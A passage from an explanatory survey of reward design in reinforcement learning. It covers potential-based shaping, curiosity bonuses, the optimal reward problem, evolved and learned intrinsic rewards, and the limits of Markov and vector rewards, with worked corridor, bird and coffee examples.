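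The step from cell 2 back to cell 1 shows why. The shaped agent has zeros in its table, so its error equals the reward, −0.171. The other agent's table has 0.9 for stepping left from cell 2 and a value of 0.81 for cell 1, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, which is also −0.171. Wiewiora shows by induction that the errors stay equal however long the agents learn, because Φ(s) is always included in both the second agent's table entries and the first agent's rewards.

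The two tables continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Agents usually choose actions by comparing the entries for a state, so this difference doesn't affect their choices, whether they always take the largest entry or sometimes act at random.

Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose agent stores its values in a table should fill in the table with the potentials instead of using shaping. This is harder with a neural network, which has no table entries to fill in, and Lidayan and colleagues give this as a reason for using extra rewards when the designer knows something useful. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also warns that the conditions for exact equivalence are unrealistically strict, since the two agents must learn from the same sequence of experiences.

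### A safe hint can still be a bad one

The theorem concerns the policy that is best once learning is over and doesn't limit how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by steering the agent away from places it needs to explore.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial value estimates are too low. Suppose the corridor agent receives the rewards in the table above, but its table of value estimates starts with −1 everywhere instead of 0. If its first step is left, into the wall of cell 0, it gets −0.073. The error is −0.073 + 0.9 × (−1) + 1, or about +0.027, so the estimate for pushing against the wall goes up and the agent pushes again. Unless it sometimes acts at random, it will keep pushing for the rest of its life.

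*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested true values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid and likewise found that the benefit depended on the table's starting entries. Its analysis favours starting slightly below zero, because a single correct step then raises the entry for that action above the others, while entries that start at zero stay tied.

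In the navigation task, a natural choice of potential can mislead a learner. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava, which ends the run. One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5, and the best ordinary step forward earns a shaping reward of about 0.12. Stepping in the lava earns 0.5, because the potential goes to zero when the run ends. Over a whole run, dying and succeeding earn the same total from shaping, so the guarantee holds. But an agent that hasn't yet reached the goal has little else to learn from, and the lava gives it the larger immediate reward.

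Adding 1 to every potential except the final one, which stays at zero, helps. The reward then falls by 0.01 on each ordinary step and by 1 on the last step, so entering the lava gives a reward of −0.5. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either version.

### Li's second signal as a reward

Wiewiora's result means that the reward can carry much of the knowledge Li assigned to a second signal, the inherited Q-values. For example, a designer who wants an agent to fear heights could give places near an edge a low potential. The agent would then get a negative reward as it approached an edge, even if it had never fallen, and the best policy would not change.

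Li partly anticipates this by granting that the two signals may not need to be separated computationally, but doesn't want to rely on manipulating the scalar reward "on an ad-hoc basis". Potential-based shaping is a principled way to manipulate it.

A potential doesn't carry everything that an inherited table of Q-values can, though, because it raises the starting values of all the actions in a state equally. The agent still has to try a step to find out whether it was right. An agent that inherits the correct Q-values reaches the food in 4 steps, while the shaped agent may need 11. In some versions the potential also depends on the action, but to be safe, these versions have to change how the agent chooses its actions as well as its reward.

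The agent must also be able to use the verdicts. Li's agent can't, because it never looks at a corrected entry again. Shaping helps the corridor agent only because that agent has no clock.

The designer also has to choose the potential. The true values would work, but they amount to a solution of the task, and a designer who had them would hardly need the agent to learn. A rough guess can work too. A designer who knows only that the food is somewhere to the right could set each cell's potential to a tenth of its number, with 0 for the cell where the run ends. Each step right that stops short of the food then adds between 0.07 and 0.09 to the reward, and each step left from cells 1 to 3 subtracts between 0.10 and 0.12.

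A machine can also supply the guess. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that interprets images, and relies on the theorem to keep the model's mistakes from changing the best policy. *TACO* (2026) applies the idea to language models that use tools. It rewards a model for how much its chances of success improved between two points in its work. The theorem supports this design but doesn't guarantee the result, because the training method rescales rewards within groups of attempts.

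### Curiosity and the noisy television

Often the designer doesn't know where the reward is. A common solution is to give the agent a bonus for exploring, much as evolution seems to have made exploring rewarding for monkeys and children. In one kind of curiosity bonus, the agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and it gets a larger bonus when the prediction is worse. As the agent gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so it moves on.

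This fails if something in the environment is random. For example, if cell 0 of the corridor has a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent pushes against the wall, the agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never fades. If each picture earns a bonus of 0.1, watching forever is worth 1, whereas walking to the food is worth 0.729.

Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions instead may lead it to sit in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, agents with a different curiosity bonus tend to seek out danger, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

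Forbes and colleagues found a way to keep such bonuses without changing the best policy. The agent receives its curiosity bonuses during an episode, then a penalty at the last step that subtracts them all. The penalty is increased to make up for discounting, so that each bonus is canceled exactly. In two small environments, this stopped agents from settling on a worse policy, and it sometimes sped up training.

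The deduction that cancels an earlier bonus has to grow with each step of delay to offset discounting, which is a problem in long episodes. With γ at 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 ten steps later takes a deduction of 0.29. With γ at 0.99, the deduction grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps. A later method makes each deduction after a fixed delay, and another fades the bonuses out over the course of training. But Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods on Montezuma's Revenge in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and none did better than the ordinary curiosity bonus.

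They argue that these methods are stricter than necessary. Potential-based shaping adds the same total whatever the agent does, but an extra reward can favour a bad action a little without making it the best one. In cell 2, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. Stepping right therefore remains the best action if the curiosity bonus for stepping left is less than the difference of 0.171 and no other curiosity reward follows.

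The ADOPS method estimates the value of the real rewards and the value of the bonuses separately. If an action is worse by the real rewards, ADOPS cuts its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If an action is among the best, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it there. Because ADOPS adjusts the bonus to the environment the agent is in, it doesn't contradict the converse of the 1999 theorem, which is about bonuses fixed in advance for every possible environment.

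On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS beat both the ordinary curiosity bonus and the earlier safe methods. But its proof assumes the true values are known, and a real agent has only its current estimates. Before the agent has found any reward, those estimates can't identify which actions are bad, and so which bonuses to cut.

### Rewarding what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues raise another objection to taking back curiosity rewards at the end of an episode: what an agent has observed doesn't become worthless when the episode ends. They instead apply shaping to the Bayes-adaptive problem, where the agent's state includes its history, so a potential can depend on what the agent knows as well as where it is.

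They split the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward an agent could expect from its present position with only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much its experience has changed that expectation. In the slot-machine example with a prior of 0.3, an agent with 99 pulls left can expect 70.86 if it hasn't tried the unknown arm. If it has just found that the arm pays, it can expect 99, so the information is worth 28.14. A noisy television provides plenty of information in one sense, but that information has zero value because it doesn't help the agent collect reward.

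Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem also applies to learning algorithms. If the extra reward is γ times the potential of the new history minus the potential of the old one, the potentials cancel as before, and the learning algorithm that is best with the extra reward is also best without it. Any other kind of extra reward favours a worse learning algorithm in at least one problem.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent network to play two-armed slot machines. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the network had 10 pulls to find the better arm and profit from it. Without shaping, the outer program began with networks that switched arms too often, and it corrected this only gradually. So the researchers added a hint based on how many times the network had pulled the first arm that paid.

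Using this count as a potential helped the program find good networks sooner, and the program still ended up with the best strategy. When the count was added as a plain bonus, the program produced networks that stuck with the first arm that gave a reward, even when that was the bad arm and the reward came by luck.

The outer program compares whole lifetimes of learning, but an ordinary agent looks for the best way to act in each state and doesn't treat its experience as part of that state. For such agents, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the potential never falls during training and can't rise beyond some limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the extra reward can't make a much worse policy look best. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so an agent with a single life might die before it happens.

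In an experiment with 100 levers, one lever gives a reward of 10 and the others give nothing. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ at 0.9, an agent that has tried n levers gets an extra reward of 0.9(n + 1) − n for pulling a new lever and 0.9n − n for pulling an old one, so the extra reward is always 0.9 higher for a new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull adds −10, so the hint no longer affects its choice.

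Agents with this hint tried more levers than agents without it and settled on the right one. Agents that instead got a bonus for varying their last ten pulls kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

Lidayan and colleagues also used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag. It has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. They compared three hints based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

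| Hint | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance as a plain bonus | The agent learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus |
| Distance as an ordinary potential | The best policy was unchanged, but learning was no better than without a hint |
| Greatest distance reached so far, smoothed, as a potential | The agent reached the flag sooner and didn't exploit the hint |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary potential failed because it penalizes the car for rolling back down, which it must do to build up speed. The greatest distance reached so far never decreases, so the agent keeps the reward for having learned to climb higher.

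They propose a similar fix for curiosity. The designer can set the potential to the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of test observations, instead of rewarding the agent for each bad prediction. A noisy television can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the agent eventually has no reason to keep watching.

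## Should an agent learn from the same reward its designer judges it by?

Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that is best once learning is over. An agent with a short life or a poor learning method may never reach that policy, so preserving it may not help much. The designer could instead choose whatever reward makes the agent behave best over the life it will have, even if a perfect learner would behave badly under that reward.

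A designer can use two reward functions, judging the agent's behaviour by one (the designer's objective) and having the agent learn from the other (the guiding reward). In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call these two roles evaluation and guidance, and point out that conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both.

### The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward problem is to find the guiding reward whose learner scores best on the designer's objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed it as a question about evolution. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restates it for a designer who is building one agent. In slightly simplified notation, the best guiding reward is

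R* = argmax over R in C of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ].

Here C is the set of candidate rewards, and G(R) is the agent when it learns from reward R. Putting this agent in the environment M produces a history h of everything that happens in its life. U(h) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over chance events. In principle, the designer could give each reward in C to a fresh agent, let it live, score its life, and keep the reward with the highest average score.

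The designer's score covers the agent's whole life, including the mistakes it makes while learning. A reward that leads to decent behaviour in the first week can therefore produce a higher score than one that leads to perfect behaviour only on the last day.

If the candidate rewards include the designer's objective, the best candidate is by definition at least as good as that objective. But a designer who guesses at a guiding reward can still choose a worse one, such as the bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles.

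Bratman and colleagues describe reward shaping as a special case of this problem. In the general problem, unlike in reward shaping, the best guiding reward depends on the learner. Two agents with the same task and objective may need different guiding rewards because they have different weaknesses.

### Why only limited agents benefit

Suppose the corridor agent already knows how the corridor works, but plans only a few steps ahead. If it can't foresee reaching the food, it moves at random. The designer now adds 0.1 to the reward for each step right and subtracts 0.1 for each step left. The average number of steps to the food is:

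| Steps the agent plans ahead | Reward for food only | Reward for food and for moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A different reward helps only agents that plan one to three steps ahead. An agent that doesn't plan ignores reward, and one that plans four steps ahead already takes the shortest route.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found the same pattern in a harder task. A simulated bird lives in a grid of three corridors, with a worm at the far end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's objective is the number of worms the bird eats. The bird can see the worm, learns from experience where each move leads, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead to foresee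 eating the worm.

The candidate rewards had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. If the bird last took an action in a particular situation c steps ago, the second part is 1 − 1/c when it takes that action there again, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mix of the two parts.

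When the bird did not plan ahead, or planned eight or more steps ahead, the best mix did no better than a reward for worms alone. At depths in between, it did much better. In some cases, the bird ate at least as much as one that planned two steps further but received a reward only for worms.

An unlimited agent finds the policy with the highest expected return for whatever reward it is given. If that reward is the designer's objective, the agent's policy already has the highest possible expected score on the objective, so a different reward can't improve it. Sorg and colleagues put this forward as a conjecture, and Bratman and colleagues later list it as a result.

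However, "unlimited" has to cover knowledge as well as computing power. In the slot-machine example, the agent with the 0.001 prior calculated correctly but still missed the better arm. A designer who knows that the arm pays could offer a one-off bonus of 0.6 for trying it. The agent expects to lose only 0.56 over 100 pulls by trying the arm, so it would do so and discover that the arm is better. The guiding reward would make up for a bad prior, but only because the designer knew something the agent didn't.

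### A bird that can't see the worm

In another version of the task, the bird can see the worm only when standing on it. The bird can now plan any distance ahead, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It treats its current observation as all that matters, so its model predicts worms where it has found them before.

Singh and colleagues tested three guiding rewards in this version, each over 200 lives of 10,000 steps:

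| Guiding reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus doing something not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it acted on its false predictions and got stuck. The best mix of rewards gave doing something different nearly seven times the weight of eating.

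Designers usually want exploration to fade as an agent learns, but this bird has to keep exploring for life because the worm's location changes each time the bird eats. Potential-based shaping couldn't have produced this result because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and with its faulty model, the bird gets stuck if it follows the policy that looks best under the eating reward.

Improving the bird's memory helped even more than improving its reward. Sorg and colleagues also built a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked. Rewarded only for eating, this bird ate about 50% more worms than the forgetful bird did with the best guiding reward.

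Another experiment tested a different weakness, in which the bird's sensors couldn't distinguish between two dark cells in the middle of the grid. With a reward only for worms, the bird kept entering and leaving the dark area on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. The best guiding reward included a penalty for going where the bird's predictions had been wrong. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. A rounded version of the same reward also worked well in a world where a fan blew the bird away from the worm, so the designer might not need to search for a new reward in every environment.

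### Rewards that evolve

Animals learn from something other than the measure of their evolutionary success. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but no animal learns from a running count of its descendants.

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated this arrangement. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One evaluated its situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned to favour those that improved the evaluation. Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations the first network should rate as good. Creatures with a useful evaluation network tended to live long enough to reproduce, and those with a harmful one tended to die out.

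Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived better than those with only one. When they ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, it eventually died out, so an evolved evaluation can serve a population well for a long time without guaranteeing its survival.

According to the survey *Learning and evolution*, an animal's senses supply a huge amount of information that bears only indirectly on how well the animal is doing, and evolution may be able to turn this information into a reinforcement signal that the animal generates for itself.

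Singh and colleagues classify Ackley and Littman's evaluations as secondary rewards, which are predictions of reward that also act as rewards. The Q-values that Li's agents inherit are similar in this respect. Singh and colleagues wanted to evolve the primary reward instead and let the agent learn its own values.

### Learning to drink

The first experiment takes place in a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations stay fixed during an agent's life but change from one life to the next. The agent's fitness rises by one for each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating satisfies its hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

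Each agent used ordinary Q-learning for a single life of 75,000 steps, with no resets. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the important difference is in the top row. Thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, although the designer's objective doesn't include thirst.

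For comparison, Singh and colleagues looked for the best reward that depended only on hunger, allowing any value for being hungry and any value for not being hungry. The choice of values matters because a small penalty for hunger makes the agent explore. Its table starts close to zero, so each action the agent tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried, much as if every entry had started at 1.

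Even so, many rewards did better than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered. Under some rewards, the agent spent far more time not thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

An agent that learns from hunger alone gets no reward for drinking until it has crossed the grid and eaten. Value then has to spread back from the food to the water one step at a time, as it did in the corridor. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the reward at once. Water is useful in every version of this world, so the designer can build that into the reward and leave the agent to learn where the water is, which varies.

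### Practising on empty boxes

The second experiment uses the same grid, but with two boxes in the corners instead of food and water. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat the food during that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. In the harder version, agents live for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first half, so nothing an agent does in that time can raise its fitness.

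Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave the agent 0.5 for having just eaten when both boxes were open, and 0.3 when only one was. It subtracted 0.05 on most steps when the agent was hungry, but only 0.01 when a box was half-open.

Opening an empty box therefore briefly raised an agent's reward, and agents spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. When the food arrived, they ate at close to their full rate from the start. Agents rewarded only for eating had to discover then that boxes contained food. They also tended to stay at one box until it closed, although running between the two would have brought them more food.

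Someone watching the first half of such a life might say that the agent was playing. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a payoff. Eating and opening boxes both earn primary reward here, and differ only in how directly they lead to fitness. Singh and colleagues also found rewards that made agents keep both boxes open even longer, but those agents spent too little time eating.

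They doubt that shaping would have worked as well. Shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with a different table of values, which it could have unlearned before any food appeared. They also accept that, in a world that stayed the same, an agent with a long enough life could learn the best policy from a reward given only for eating. The other reward's advantage was that the agent learned faster from it.

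### The best reward depends on the length of the life

Sorg shows this with another grid. Worms are in one corner and fish in another, and the agent needs a worm as bait to catch a fish. The designer's objective gives 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it past barriers without eating it, and repeat the trip for each fish.

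Sorg searched for the best guiding reward for lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The designer always valued fish 25 times as much as worms. For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best guiding reward led the agent to live almost entirely on worms. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, it led the agent to learn to fish, which took about 12,000 steps.

For every length of life, an agent guided by the best reward scored higher than one guided by the designer's objective, but only slightly higher for lives of up to 25,000 steps. A designer who didn't know how long the agent would run could easily choose the wrong reward. For example, a reward suited to a life of 25,000 steps would keep an agent that lived twice as long eating worms.

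### The cost of finding the reward

These comparisons don't count the work of searching for a reward function. Each agent in the box experiment had only one lifetime, but the researchers had tried 54,000 reward functions on simulated agents before choosing one. Meinert and colleagues object to this kind of hidden help.

Bratman and colleagues use the term "weak mitigation" when a better guiding reward exists, however much computing time it takes to find. They use "strong mitigation" when the designer does better by spending some of the agent's computing time on finding a good reward than by spending all of it on choosing actions.

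The agent in this test has two parts. The actor plans and acts using a guiding reward. The critic chooses that reward and uses the designer's objective to learn how well its choices work. From outside, this looks like an ordinary agent that receives one scalar reward, but it searches for a guiding reward internally during its lifetime.

Bratman and colleagues report that this agent did better than a conventional one with the same computing time per decision, in simple grid worlds and in the board game Othello. The designer still has to supply the set of rewards the critic can choose from, but the result shows that a guiding reward doesn't always have to come from earlier lives or from a person who already knows what works.

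### Learning a reward function over many lifetimes

Searching every candidate is practical only when there are few of them. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* uses a recurrent neural network as the reward function and improves it gradually. The method works as follows:

1. A new agent starts with a random policy and a task from some collection of tasks.
2. The agent learns over many episodes, using only the rewards that the network produces. The network receives the agent's entire history as input, including the real rewards.
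3. An outer program works out how changing the network would have changed the agent's learning. It adjusts the network to increase the total real reward over the agent's lifetime.
4. The program repeats this with new agents and passes on only the network.

Tracing a reward's effect through a whole lifetime would take too much computation, so the program traces it through a limited number of policy updates and uses a learned estimate for the rest of the lifetime.

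In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in one place for all 200 episodes of a life but moved between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there without exploring further. Two standard curiosity bonuses tended to keep the agent exploring even after it had found the goal.

Another task had three objects with unknown values. In each life, the values were random, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always chose C would get 0.25 per episode on average. A was worth zero on average, but an agent that tried both A and C and kept the better one could expect about 0.40 per episode after that. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try both A and C, and settle on the better one.

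In a third task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the agent's current habit a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster when the values changed.

Much of the learning in these experiments takes place in the reward function. The reward network can carry the agent's observations from one episode to the next, while the agent can do so only through changes in its policy. A simpler reward network that saw only the current step did much worse. So the agent learned from one number at each step, but a network with a memory of the agent's whole life computed that number.

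### New controls and new learners

The same work compared inherited rewards with inherited policies. When the controls stayed the same, RL², the recurrent learner that Duan and colleagues introduced, did better than agents trained on the learned reward. RL² could already move around, while an agent with an inherited reward had to learn this from scratch.

The learned reward was more useful when the agent changed. New agents could learn from it when their controls were reversed or when they could also move diagonally. It also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although the outer program had developed it with a different learning method. RL² did poorly with reversed controls, as did MAML, which passes on a starting policy that can adapt quickly. Neither could use the diagonal moves without modification.

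The reason is the same as in the corridor with swapped controls. The reward depends on where the agent gets to, not on which button it pressed. But the comparison is a little unfair to RL², which trained with only one set of controls. If reversed controls had been common in its training, it might have learned to test its controls at the start of each life.

The researchers call these experiments, which used small grid worlds, a proof of concept. They don't claim that the reward is generally the best place to store knowledge. Several of them later worked on DiscoRL, which learns the whole learning rule instead of only the reward.

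### What evolution can pass on

Animals also inherit some knowledge, but their genes can carry only so much. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding at most 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each would take more than 15,000 times as much space, so most of the detail has to come from general rules of growth and from experience.

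This doesn't prove that evolution has to work through rewards, since a compact rule can also build a reflex, or a circuit like the one behind fear of heights in mice. The stronger reason for evolution to use rewards is that some useful facts hold for nearly every member of a species, while others vary from one life to the next. Genes can make water rewarding to a thirsty animal, but they can't encode where the nearest river is.

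Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. They argue that people who fully understood the causes and probabilities in their world would reproduce most successfully if their only desire were to have as many descendants as possible. Because people lack that understanding, they reproduce more successfully if they want food and sex directly. Similarly, Sorg and colleagues found with the bird that a separate guiding reward helped only when the learner was limited.

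Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that evolution doesn't simply maximise a score, which is a problem for treating it as a designer. An organism only has to survive and reproduce well enough, and there is no single scale for ranking grass against grasshoppers. They also suggest that something like natural selection may operate inside the brain during one life, and could act on reward functions as well as behaviour. If so, an animal might improve its own guiding rewards, as Bratman's critic does.

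### Several signals in one brain

Even a well-chosen reward may be the wrong signal for training some parts of a brain. Suppose a deer hears a twig snap and feels afraid. If this unpleasant feeling trained its hearing as well as its movements, the deer might learn not to hear twigs. It would then feel less fear, but it could also miss an approaching wolf. An attack would train it to hear twigs again, but the deer might not survive. It is safer to train perception by a different standard from the main reward, such as how well it predicts what comes next.

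A young songbird has to learn both which sounds to make and when to practise instead of looking for food. If a single reward rose with the quality of the song, good singers would have the most reason to practise and beginners the least. If it fell instead, beginners would practise but learn to sing badly. Separate signals solve this because the system that controls the voice can get more reward for a better song, while the system that chooses what to do next gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

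But the bird could learn from a single reward, given whenever it beat its best song so far, much as the mountain car earned a reward for climbing higher than before. Beginners have more room to improve, so they would have more reason to practise. The example shows that separate signals can be convenient, not that they are necessary.

There is also evidence of varied signals in brains. Hamidi and Deacon cite work by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which individual dopamine neurons carry different reward prediction errors that relate to different features of the situation. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The finding challenges neuroscientists' long-standing description of dopamine neurons as broadcasting a single error, but it doesn't show that the brain has several goals. A learner with one overall reward could still split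 its prediction error into parts, each correcting the expectations attached to one feature.

Hamidi and Deacon accept that having several drives doesn't rule out a scalar reward. A fixed formula can combine the drives, as in a 2014 model by Keramati and Gutkin. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, and its total drive is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its reward is the amount by which an action reduces this total. Drinking one unit lowers the total to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. Eating one unit lowers it to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The reward is a single number, but it is larger when the animal meets the more urgent need. If the importance of each need depends on the circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. Hamidi and Deacon think the harder cases are needs with lethal limits, where the animal has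 to stay within bounds instead of maximising anything.

Even if an agent's drives can be combined into one number, it may learn better from separate signals. Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations by Dulberg and colleagues (2023) in which agents had to meet several bodily needs at once. Some agents consisted of competing "selves", each of which learned to satisfy one need, while others learned from a single measure that combined all the needs. In complex, changing environments, the agents with several selves met their overall needs better, though their success could still be summed up in one number.

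## What can a reward with several parts say that a single number cannot?

A vector reward consists of several numbers, one for each objective. It may help an agent learn, as the agents with several selves illustrate. It might also express a goal that no single number can.

These advantages are separate. The +1 for food in cell 40 expressed the designer's goal perfectly but taught a beginner almost nothing.

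### One coffee a day

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study expression alone and leave learning for later work. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to an agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can describe the task in three ways:

- a set of policies that she would accept
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
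- a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through

Her reward has to be a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Abel and colleagues found examples of each kind of task that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Suppose a robot makes either tea or coffee every morning and every evening. Its owner wants exactly one coffee a day and doesn't mind when. The robot observes only whether it is morning or evening.

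Let m be the return the robot gains by making coffee instead of tea every morning, and e the return it gains by doing so every evening. Compared with making only tea, the other policies gain:

| Policy | Gain | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tea both times | 0 | No |
| Coffee in the morning only | m | Yes |
| Coffee in the evening only | e | Yes |
| Coffee both times | m + e | No |

For both acceptable policies to beat making only tea, m and e must both be positive. But then m + e is larger than either, so the best policy is to make coffee both times.

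For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" if the agent observes only its position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if two policies are both optimal, any mixture of their actions is optimal too. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is zigzagging between north and east. Likewise, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

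The coffee problem disappears if the robot can remember what it made in the morning, because the designer can then give +1 in the evening for making the other drink. This reward is still a single number, and it is Markov because the state now includes the morning's drink. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others resolved the original example in 2022 by enlarging the state. So the example shows a limit of rewards without memory, not of single numbers.

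### Finding a reward when one exists

Some goals are easy to express. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer who wants one particular policy can give a reward of +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. But the designer would already need to know the solution to write this reward.

For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none:

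1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward received there.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
3. Look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return, and give the others a return that is lower by at least some margin.
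4. Make the margin as large as possible. If it is above zero, the rewards express the task. If it isn't, no Markov reward does.

In the coffee example, equal returns for the acceptable policies require m = e. Then the margin over making only tea can't exceed m, and the margin over making coffee both times can't exceed −m. The largest margin that satisfies both conditions is 0, so the procedure reports that no reward exists.

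The search in the third and fourth steps is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on random sets of policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also tested the reward produced by the procedure on a Q-learning agent in a small grid with a goal and a fire. The agent quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The quick learning is unsurprising, since the designed reward contained a lot of knowledge about which policies were good.

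The procedure requires a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a reward can express a task in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward, even if one exists for each possible environment.

### Two numbers with limits

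*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) captures the same two-state task with a vector reward. A policy is acceptable if its return on each component meets some minimum, so the agent no longer has to maximise anything.

In the coffee version, tea earns (0, 0) and coffee earns (1, −1). The minimum returns are 2 for the first component and −8 for the second. With γ at 0.9 and a first drink in the morning, the returns are:

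| Policy | First component | Second component | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea both times | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coffee in the morning only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Coffee in the evening only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Coffee both times | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that for any set of deterministic policies (ones that always take the same action in the same state), some vector reward with minimums picks out that set, provided the designer doesn't want to separate policies that lead to the same behaviour. The reward never needs more components than there are policies outside the set.

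However, the second component here is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The robot could receive one number per drink and aim for a total between 2 and 8, since the rule for judging the total is what captures the task.

The method also cannot exclude some policies that act randomly. A robot that tosses a coin before making each drink has an average return of (5, −5), which meets both minimums, even though it makes two coffees on a quarter of days and none on another quarter. Its average use of each drink is exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so any choice of components and minimums that accepts both of those policies also accepts the coin-tossing one.

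### When a single number is enough

To find out when Sutton's reward hypothesis holds, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, including uncertain prospects such as a coin toss between two histories. A scalar Markov reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
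- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If someone prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a 50% chance of an apple to a 50% chance of a banana, when the other 50% brings chocolate either way. The same holds for every other probability.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
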